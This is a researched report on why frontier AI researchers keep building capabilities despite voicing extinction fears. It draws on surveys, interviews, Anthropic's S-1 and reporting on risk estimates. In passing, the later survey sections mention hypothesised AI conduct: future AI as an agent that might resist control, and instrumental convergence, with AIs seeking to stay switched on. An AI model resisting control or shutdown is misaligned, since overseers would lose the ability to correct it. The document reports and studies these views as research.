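# Why frontier AI researchers push capabilities: evidence from surveys, interviews, documents and behaviour

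## The motives in question and how they can be measured

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test the most capable AI systems. Most work at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some say the technology could put millions of people out of work or kill everyone, yet they keep building it. The usual explanations are curiosity, belief in a mission, the view that it is better for them to build it than for others to, money, and status.

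The puzzle reached the general news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all* reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him within minutes and put the risk of human extinction over the next decade above 10%. The writer Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed laboratory researchers off the record, told the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that estimates of about 10% are not unusual among them. She said that most people she knows in the industry also expect mass job losses within a few years.

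Hubinger leads research on steering and controlling future AI systems, so he is a poor example of someone who fears the technology but works to make it more powerful. NPR also noted that many researchers, but not all, share Coxon's concerns. The puzzle would be partly solved if the people who fear AI and the people who build it were different people in the same firms. Sun's interviews suggest that the two groups overlap, but not by how much.

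### Terms

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research aims to make them safe. The two overlap, so a researcher can honestly describe the same work as either. Most people who do capabilities research care whether their models are aligned (whether the models pursue the goals their makers intend), Sun told 80,000 Hours, and an unaligned model is hard to sell.

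Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Consolidation here means merging competing frontier efforts into one international project. It matters to the study of motives because some reasons for building AI depend on having rivals, which a merger would remove.

### The five motives

Curiosity is the wish to find out whether something can be done and what happens when it is. An influential figure in the AI world told Sun that he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. In her experience, few people in the field go that far, but the remark is a useful example because he was interested in the problem itself and mentioned no salary, competitor or benefit to anyone.

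A person with a mission wants a particular outcome and sees the work as the way to get it. Sun describes researchers who expect AGI to cure all disease, make goods very cheap and free people from wage labour, and who accept serious risks for that future. Because the motive depends on the hoped-for outcome, it should weaken in anyone who comes to think the outcome is unlikely or that a slower route would reach it more safely.

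"Better us than others" is a race-dependent motive, meaning a reason for building AI that holds only while someone else would otherwise build it. Sun hears a version in which a worried Anthropic researcher reasons that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep competing if Anthropic dropped out, so it is better to stay and make a safer product. "Us" can also be a country. Mint reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they want the United States, not an authoritarian regime, to control the most powerful AI.

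Some invented figures make the dependence exact. Suppose that a laboratory's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they build the technology and 15% if a less careful rival builds it. If the rival is certain to go ahead, taking part lowers the risk from 15% to 10%. If there is only an even chance that the rival goes ahead, staying out leaves a risk of 7.5%, and taking part raises it. In general, let *q* be the probability that others build it anyway, *r*(others) the risk if they do, and *r*(us) the risk if we do. Building reduces the risk only when

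*r*(us) < *q* × *r*(others).

The formula favors the builders. It assumes their system replaces the rival's, though both may arrive, and it leaves out the chance that their entry speeds up the rival.

Much therefore depends on *q*. Techno-determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever any one person or group decides, amounts to setting *q* at or near 1. It is not a motive, since someone who thinks AGI is inevitable could just as well do something else, but it removes an objection to working on capabilities, and any of the five motives can then be reason enough to do so. Companies reason in a similar way. Anthropic set out its position in its S-1, the registration statement that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi takes the company to mean that it will not slow development on its own, and that most measures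 to slow it must cover the whole industry.

The financial motive in this field comes mostly from equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the employer, which staff usually earn over several years (vesting). Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at $83 each. At that price, its employees' combined stake was worth around $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 workers, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely and aren't known outside the company. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, used a model to estimate that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra's model put the number at roughly 2,800, including former employees. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value than the market gave on the first day, which may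 account for some of the gap.

The money motive can also be defensive. Some young workers in Silicon Valley fear falling into a "permanent underclass" in a future where AI does the work and only those who own part of it have any economic leverage. For them, a job at a laboratory is a kind of insurance because it can come with a stake in the company. They want the stake because they expect the technology to succeed, so more alarming forecasts could strengthen the motive.

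Different groups award status for different things. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is about the lowest-status label a person can have among startup founders and their investors, and she thinks this steers impressionable young people away from cautious work. She finds something closer to the opposite among technical researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists behind the field's largest advances have raised the alarm about safety, which gives technical safety work prestige. Anyone who claims that a person builds AI for status therefore needs to specify whose esteem that person wants.

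### Why motives are hard to measure

People hold several motives at once. The worried Anthropic researcher in Sun's account thinks that rivals would carry on, hopes to make the product safer, and also wants a share of the proceeds. A questionnaire that allows one answer would record only one of these reasons. Allowing several answers would show which reasons are present, but not which of them would be enough alone. Two researchers could tick the same three boxes even if only one of them would quit if the shares became worthless.

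People also justify their choices afterwards. Someone who takes a job for the pay may later come to believe that AGI is inevitable, and two years on will give an interviewer the same answer as someone who took the job because of that belief. Knowing when a person first expressed the belief helps to tell these cases apart. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superhuman AI, declined on the podcast Clearer Thinking to say what motivates the chief executives of the large laboratories, but pointed out that many of them wrote about the subject long before they were billionaires. That counts against the theory that they made up a mission to defend a fortune. It does not rule out an early desire for status, and the belief that got a person started may not be the one that keeps them working now.

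People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Which answers look good depends on the audience. Sun suggests that an executive who cares little about safety may claim to care a great deal, because the best researchers do care and would otherwise go elsewhere. In startup circles she sees the reverse, with founders advertising that they intend to automate all human labour, because it sounds bold. She calls this "vice signalling". An interviewer who assumed that everyone exaggerates their good motives would misjudge those founders.

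Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, suggested that much of this talk might be posing. Sun granted that the "permanent underclass" is in many ways an edgy joke, but said she knows people who took jobs at AI labs because of it. Sun is right to appeal to behaviour, but her reply is weaker evidence than it seems, because she knows why they took the jobs only from what they told her.

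Anthropic's statements about AI risk show how much the audience matters. Hubinger wrote publicly that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. thezvi found that the S-1, which Anthropic wrote for investors and regulators, mentions existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thought the company was trying to sound as normal as it could. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the same document has 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first concerns models that behave in unintended or misaligned ways, though lawyers have their own reasons to list risks. Neither Hubinger's statement nor the prospectus measures what the staff as a whole believe.

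### Stated motives, choices and private records

A stated motive is the reason a person gives for an action, whether in a survey, an interview or a resignation letter. Stated motives are the only kind of evidence that addresses reasons directly, but they are also the most exposed to social desirability bias and self-deception. Promising anonymity helps with social desirability bias but not with self-deception.

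Revealed preference is what a person's choices, such as accepting or refusing an offer, imply about what they value. Choices usually involve giving something up, so they are harder to fake than stated motives. The typical error is to infer one motive from a choice that several could explain. Fortune (2026), using figures from the data firm Zeki, reported that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over a twelve-month period, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic had a reputation for caution, its shares were rising fast and its models were among the strongest in the world, so people who cared about safety, people who cared about money and people who wanted the most interesting work could all have made the same move.

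Staying at a company is just as ambiguous as evidence of motive. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that the staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Benson runs a market in shares, so he would naturally see their decision in financial terms, but someone devoted to the company's mission would have stayed too.

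Holding equity does not prove a wish to be rich either, since someone who means to give most of the money away wants it to serve a mission. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and receive a three-to-one company match, while later hires can pledge up to a quarter at one-to-one. These pledges go to charity, according to thezvi's account of the S-1. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually. The pledges are not binding, and each founder also planned to sell about $250 million worth of shares in the offering.

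Hindsight can also mislead. Anthropic's staff options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price (the price at which the holder may buy a share) of 52 cents, against $83 at the listing. Those who joined early became very rich, but they could not have known they would. To infer a motive from a job choice, one needs to know how the offer looked at the time and which other offers the person turned down.

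Private records are emails, diaries and messages that the writer did not intend for the public. A founder writing to a possible investor or recruit is still trying to persuade someone, and only a diary comes close to having no reader. Selection is a larger source of error, because private papers usually come out through lawsuits and leaks, and the people who release them choose the passages that serve their case. The papers also belong mostly to founders and executives. Ordinary researchers' messages seldom surface, so a historian can know very little about why thousands of people joined these companies, even with plenty of evidence about why a few men started them.

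### The sampling problem

A well-worded question still has to reach frontier AI researchers, and there are not many of them. There appears to be no published count of research staff at the main laboratories, only total headcounts that include roles such as law and sales. Anthropic employed roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to S-1 figures reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Together, the two companies would have somewhere between 10,000 and 13,000 employees across all roles.

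The research organisation Epoch AI warns that the two companies' staff counts are published sporadically and are hard to verify. In an analysis of job advertisements, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's. Open positions may not reflect the mix of current staff, so these shares cannot simply be subtracted from the totals. Still, a good part of the headcount plainly does no research. The combined number of researchers at the two firms seems likely to be in the low thousands, but this is a guess.

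Surveys of AI researchers mostly miss those who work at frontier laboratories. Organisers usually take names from the author lists of academic conferences, which include many university staff and students. Frontier laboratories now publish only part of their work, and many of their staff never appear on these lists. Those who are invited may have signed confidentiality agreements, and they have little to gain by replying. They may therefore reply at a lower rate than academics, which organisers cannot detect if they do not record employers. If frontier staff make up 5% of respondents and are 20 percentage points more likely than the others to name a particular motive, including them raises the overall share who name it by only one point.

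Interviewers can reach researchers at frontier labs, but only those willing to talk, who are often friends of friends. Those who speak on the record have frequently just resigned, as Coxon had, and people who leave because of the danger are unlikely to share the motives of the colleagues who stay.

The population also changes quickly. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Answers collected in 2023 therefore cover only the earlier recruits, who chose a small company whose shares might have become worthless. Many of the later recruits joined when it was already one of the most valuable businesses in the world.

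## Surveys that asked AI researchers why they chose their work

Few surveys have asked people in AI why they took their jobs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, ran two in 2019 and 2020. An AI company paid for another in late 2024. The PhD graduates who answered CSET's first survey valued interesting work more than salary, while the respondents in 2024 put pay first. None of the three surveys singled out frontier laboratories.

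### Recent PhD graduates, 2019

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people with a doctorate on an AI topic from one of the 20 top-ranked US programmes. Most had graduated between 2014 and 2018. The team found email addresses for 2,325 of them and received 254 completed questionnaires between November 2019 and January 2020, a response rate of 11%.

One question listed features of a job and asked how important each was in making a job attractive: extremely, somewhat or not at all. Four features led, and between 64% and 70% of respondents called each of them extremely important:

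- opportunities for growth
- colleagues and professional culture
- the ability to pursue their own research interests
- interesting technical challenges

About half said the same of location, salary and positive social impact. Family considerations and access to computing power and data came lower.

Aiken and colleagues also averaged the ratings, counting "extremely" as 3 and "not at all" as 1. On this measure, salary came just behind the leading four, but social impact dropped to the bottom group. If roughly equal shares of graduates called the two extremely important, the lower average means that more of them called social impact not at all important, so they seem to have disagreed more about social impact than about salary.

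Respondents also selected up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose their first job after the PhD. Half or more chose each of the four leading features, and 63% chose location. Social impact mattered less here than in the ratings of an attractive job. Social desirability bias could explain the difference, since people can say they value social impact in an imaginary job without giving anything up. It is also possible that few graduates had an offer they thought would do much good. The answers about real decisions have a weakness too, because some respondents were recalling a choice several years old and had had time to find better reasons for it.

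Respondents' circumstances also affected their answers. Of the international graduates working in the United States, 61% named salary as a reason for taking their first job, compared with 41% of US citizens, and 44% named immigration concerns, which no citizens did. But when respondents rated what would make a future job attractive, Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on salary. Someone who needs a visa chooses from a different set of offers, so the reasons they give for taking a job may reflect those offers more than their values.

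The ranking omits prestige because it is not among the features the team discusses, though "colleagues" and "growth opportunities" may partly cover it. A more basic limit is that all the respondents had already spent years on AI, and the questions were about where to work, not why they worked on AI or whether they wanted it to become more capable.

Each respondent rated a typical job in two randomly assigned sectors. Academia had the highest average rating across all features, with large companies close behind. Academic jobs scored best on colleagues, technical challenges and research freedom, and large companies on pay and computing resources. Government came last on growth, colleagues and research freedom, three of the four features respondents valued most. Three-quarters would consider a job in academia, 68% at a large company and 31% in government. Familiarity may explain part of this,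 since people were most likely to consider the sector they already worked in, and recruiters had approached fewer than one in five about a job in government or at a non-profit.

Academics were also more likely to reply. They made up 54% of respondents, whereas an earlier CSET analysis of CVs found 34% of similar graduates in academia and 60% in the private sector. Many of these academics had presumably accepted lower pay in return for research freedom, so their answers would push research up the ranking and salary down. About 97 respondents (38%) worked in the private sector, at companies of every kind. Too few of them worked at OpenAI or DeepMind to analyse separately.

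### AI staff on working for the Pentagon, 2020

CSET's other survey was about the narrower choice of whether to do military work, which is closer to the puzzle of why people build what they think is dangerous. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a military image-recognition programme, and Google did not renew the contract. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) examined whether AI staff in general felt the same way.

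Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people who listed an AI skill on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. They received 160 full or partial responses, a rate of 4%. CSET later gave slightly different figures, 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%, and noted that a similar 2021 survey by the research organisation RAND had a response rate of 1.1%. Aiken and colleagues also tried an invitation that did not mention defence or security, and the response rate barely changed. The topic therefore probably did not deter most people, but those who answered may still have differed from those who did not.

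CSET reported that 38% of respondents felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Only 7% of respondents were extremely negative.

The team then asked people to write down the reason they found most convincing for doing such work, and the reason they found most convincing for refusing it. The replies fell into a few groups:

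| Reason, in respondents' own words | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| For: doing good, most often for the country | about 65% |
| For: research and funding opportunities | 40% |
| Against: causing harm | 59% |

The two shares in favour add up to more than 100% because some people gave both reasons. After harm, the most common objections were restrictions on research (such as being unable to publish), money and bureaucracy. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason to refuse.

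The order changed when respondents chose from a list of benefits instead of writing their own reasons. Interesting problems came first, and a smaller majority chose access to unique resources. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the ability to influence the Pentagon. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), Aiken said the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", which fits the answers from the list but not the written ones.

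Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the list had no option for advancing science or doing research with wide impact, so some people who had written about doing good could not find their answer on it. The other is that people may think of doing good first, then decide that interesting problems attract them more once a list reminds them of those. The wording could matter too, because the open question was about the most convincing reason, while the list was about benefits that were "personally compelling". A person can answer the open question with an argument they respect but do not act on.

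The most commonly chosen downside was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, followed by various research restrictions. Low prestige and negative reactions from peers were among the least common choices. This is only slight evidence against status as a motive, because few people like to admit that they would refuse work for the sake of appearances. Nobody gave personal pay as a written reason for taking the work, but this is weak evidence against pay as a motive, because the question was about a project and not a new job, and a project need not change anyone's salary.

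One item came close to measuring a race-dependent motive. Respondents could choose from nine factors that might make them more willing to do Pentagon work, including an increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. Of those who already felt positive about the work, 40% (about 21 people) chose this factor, compared with 9% (about 3 people) of those who felt negative. Concern about foreign threats may have led the first group to approve of the work, or they may have adopted it afterwards to justify their approval.

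#### The experiment

Aiken and colleagues also included an experiment in the questionnaire. They asked each respondent to imagine that their employer was considering a bid for a Pentagon contract, and showed them one of five descriptions of it. Two described humanitarian projects in which the company would use machine learning to help predict extreme weather, either for disaster relief in the United States or for global relief with US allies. Two described battlefield projects in which it would use machine learning in augmented reality headsets for soldiers, again with a US version and a version with allies. The fifth described a contract for back-office administration.

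Willingness to work on the project depended heavily on how the technology would be used. It was 86% for US disaster relief, 81% for global relief and 42% for the US battlefield project. Whether the project was for the United States alone or involved its allies made no significant difference. But each description went to only 19 to 27 people, so by a rough calculation, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points between the US and allied versions could easily have gone undetected.

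This is better evidence that purpose matters than a list of reasons, because respondents didn't have to say what motivated them. Each person saw a single project, and the effect of purpose was inferred by comparing groups. Respondents were also more willing to work on the humanitarian projects than on the back-office one. This suggests that a good purpose attracts people as well as removing an objection, though back-office software may just have sounded dull. The choice was hypothetical, so no one gave anything up by answering.

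Respondents most often listed the ability to provide a "global benefit (e.g., humanitarian relief)" as a factor that would increase their willingness. That option combined two ideas, and when the experiment tested them separately, only the humanitarian part had a detectable effect.

Nearly all respondents agreed they regularly think about the possible consequences of the technology they work on. Only 17% said they always know who funds their projects.

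### An employer's survey, 2024

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, paid the content studio of Semafor, a news company, to produce *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers*. Semafor's editorial staff were not involved. The survey ran from 25 November to 4 December 2024 and covered 750 AI professionals in the United States who worked in the technology industry or in the IT departments of other firms. The report does not give a response rate or explain how the organisers found the respondents.

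When respondents chose the three factors that would make them seriously consider a job offer, the most common choices were base salary and bonus (38%), the opportunity to work on cutting-edge AI (33%), and better benefits (32%). The least common, at 13%, was a match between their own values and the company's purpose. When respondents rated aspects of a job separately, 70% called job security very important, 68% said the same of salary and benefits, and 67% of work-life balance.

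Semafor and G42 nevertheless write in their introduction that compensation matters less than cutting-edge projects, freedom to experiment and a sense of shaping something bigger. In their own figures, pay ranks ahead of cutting-edge work, though by only five points. The idea that AI staff care about more than money is obviously useful to an employer that wants to recruit them.

Among the 208 respondents whom Semafor and G42 call research-focused, 44% would immediately consider an offer because of a higher salary, compared with 62% of the 239 who put AI systems into use. Research-focused respondents were more likely to rate autonomy in decisions very important (51% against 39%) and to put job security in their top three (38% against 24%).

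"Research-focused" probably does not mean here what it would mean at Google DeepMind, though. When asked about their future careers, 70% of this group were interested in IT infrastructure and support. About half of each group would consider switching jobs for a base salary between $100,000 and $200,000, far less than the average stake of roughly $44 million that Anthropic's employees held on paper at its listing. Also oddly, 521 respondents had less than three years' experience and 596 were team leads or more senior, so at least 367 must have been both. Either promotion in this field is very fast or many respondents overstated their seniority.

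### Why pay ranks differently

The CSET graduates and the Semafor respondents seem to contradict each other about money, but they answered different questions from different positions. The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Survey and type of question | Pay | Interesting work or new technology | Social good or shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, PhD graduates: rate each feature | about half "extremely important" | 64% to 70% | about half |
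| The same graduates: up to five reasons for their first job | 41% of US citizens, 61% of international graduates working in the US | half or more | 42% of US citizens |
| Semafor and G42: rate each feature | 68% "very important" | 60% to 68%, depending on experience | 50% of junior staff |
| Semafor and G42: choose the top three | 38% | 33% | 13% |

The results differ partly because the surveys covered different populations. A new PhD from a leading programme could expect a comfortable salary at almost any company, and people tend to choose between jobs based on what differs most between them. The Semafor respondents were less comfortable, with only 43% very satisfied with their salary and benefits. Two people who value money equally can rank pay differently if only one of them already has enough.

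The surveys offered different lists of answers, too. Job security ranks high in the results from Semafor and G42, but it is not among the features that Aiken and colleagues discuss, so the graduates may have had no chance to choose it. Closed lists also limit what any of these surveys can show about frontier researchers. None of the reported answers concerns reaching AGI or building a technology before a less careful rival does. Two of the five usual motives therefore hardly appear in the results, which don't show how common those motives are.

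Rating a feature as important is also different from choosing it over others, because a respondent can call every item on a list very important, and many do. Half of the junior staff in the 2024 survey rated a match with their personal values very important, but only 13% of all respondents put it in their top three. A writer could describe AI staff as idealists or as indifferent to purpose, depending on which figure they quoted.

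The percentages also depend on how many reasons people could choose. The graduates could choose five from a list of about ten, so an average reason could reach about 50%, and salary, at 41% to 61%, was a typical choice. In the 2024 survey, people could choose only three factors, and 38% chose the top one. Many people in both surveys care about pay and interesting work, but which ranks higher depends heavily on who answers and how they can answer.

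### After the pay boom

The CSET results date from before ChatGPT and before competition between laboratories drove pay for top researchers far above what 2019 graduates were likely to have been offered. A person who ranked salary in the middle then might answer differently if offered many millions.

Reporting suggests that other priorities have changed too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that some researchers worry AI will automate their own work and weaken their bargaining power, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can now. Top researchers also told Axios that they care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. In the 2019 survey, freedom already ranked near the top, but computing power ranked near the bottom. The change makes sense because training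 a frontier model now takes far more computing power than a university can afford. However, Axios interviewed sought-after researchers and did not repeat the survey, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable.

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked frontier laboratory staff why they do their work. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey, but its questions cover which concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up and where they can report problems. The non-profit Palisade Research did ask laboratory staff why they stay, in video interviews described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). However, it found them through its own contacts,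 and a disproportionate number worked on safety.

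## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about benefits, risks and inevitability

Far more AI researchers have answered surveys about their beliefs than surveys about their careers. Thousands have said how they weigh AI's benefits against its risks, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they consider AGI inevitable. These answers are only indirect evidence of motives, because none of the surveys included a question about whether the beliefs had affected anyone's choice of work.

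Surveys of belief are still useful because researchers can be motivated by the mission only if they expect large benefits from AI, and by "better us than others" only if they believe others will build it anyway. If hardly anyone held one of these beliefs, the matching motive would have to be rare, but a common belief doesn't show that the motive is common. A researcher can sincerely expect AI to cure diseases and still go to work mainly because the problems are interesting or the pay is good. Interest and pay can motivate people who have almost no opinion about AI's effect on the world, so surveys of belief can't show that those motives are rare.

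### Benefits

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which ran in June and July 2024. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written AI papers posted online between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

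Of the respondents, 87% thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. The UK's Office for National Statistics had found corresponding figures of 57% and 28% among the British public. However, the 87% includes people who think that the good and the harm roughly cancel out, and they have no obvious reason to hurry the technology along. Only those who think that the benefits are greater clearly fit the mission motive.

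Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group those with similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results, the largest group (40.9%) was ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and nearly all the rest had no clear pattern of views. Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent.

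The most common attitude among AI scientists is therefore the same mixture of high hopes and serious worry that makes frontier researchers puzzling. Many of them may have been worried about privacy or jobs rather than extinction. Even so, working on a technology one considers risky seems to be normal across the field, not just at a few companies.

Two other surveys found less optimism than the UCL team did, though they asked the question differently. In 2025, 56% of AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity while 29.1% expected a bad one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

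Belief in benefits is too widespread to explain why one researcher builds frontier models while another stays at a university. The difference may lie in the kind of benefit they expect. UCL's respondents were enthusiastic about improvements in education and work, which do not require AGI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, and 23% chose the reverse. This suggests that most AI researchers do not see reaching AGI as their mission, although the first option is hard to reject and a researcher at a frontier laboratory might say that the company does both.

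### Risks

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which received 2,778 responses in October 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

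AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the average was about 18%. About 51% of those who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, according to the blogger Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He takes this spread to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

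The median looks close to the estimate Hubinger gave at Anthropic, but his covered only extinction within the next decade, while the general question in the AI Impacts survey also covered permanent loss of power and set no deadline. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. None of the large surveys tests that claim, because none singled out those people.

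Researchers who see a serious risk do not necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In the same survey, 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If the people who answered the two questions were comparable, at least 17% of researchers saw that much risk and still did not prefer a slower pace. The true share could be much larger, and the figures don't show why these researchers answered as they did. They may have believed that faster progress would bring safety techniques sooner, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

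Opinion may have shifted since then, but the October 2026 Cybernews poll cannot establish a trend because it was small and offered different options. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of those polled wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

Many researchers' work on capabilities may not conflict with their beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted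 AGI sooner. People in the second cluster saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and they preferred to wait. Capabilities researchers in the first cluster are acting on their beliefs, so we need to explain only why they find the work attractive.

Severin Field suggests that much of the scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It could also exist because people who already worry about AI read more about safety.

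Field's own experiment gives the unfamiliarity theory little support. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI scientist who warns about advanced systems, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. None of the passages had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result also fits the possibility that people in the two clusters disagree about what AI is, not just about facts that one side has missed.

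### The dispute over how to ask about risk

UCL's researchers asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk. More common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable.

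O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way AI Impacts framed its questions undermines the findings. In their view, asking researchers to put a probability on extinction treats them as experts on the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves them no way to describe the risks in their own terms. They add that AI Impacts is an organisation focused on existential risk.

Other critics raised similar objections after the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because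 the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answered their critics in *FAQ* (Grace, October 2025). She points out that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so researchers had little chance to opt in because they were worried about AI. She also reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so unworried researchers did not leave in large numbers when extinction came up. Half of the respondents also answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

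Grace also compares response rates: 15% for her 2023 survey and 4% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and 4% were included in the analysis. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 14% reached the last question, helped by a payment of $50 each, but the response rate fell to 10% in the next survey. Neither team can rule out that its respondents differed from those who didn't respond. The bias may also run in the opposite direction from the one critics of AI Impacts suspect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

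Grace's best evidence that worried people did not inflate the results comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This answers the complaint about who took part, but it strengthens the complaint about framing. If people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same number as those who had studied it, some of them probably formed their opinion while filling in the questionnaire, and such an opinion cannot have influenced their choice of career.

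Wording can change such estimates. Grace mentions a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace doubts that this effect explains her results, because someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She also says she knows of only one study that has found it. Still, she accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and unreliable, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

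Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence of how likely they consider extinction.

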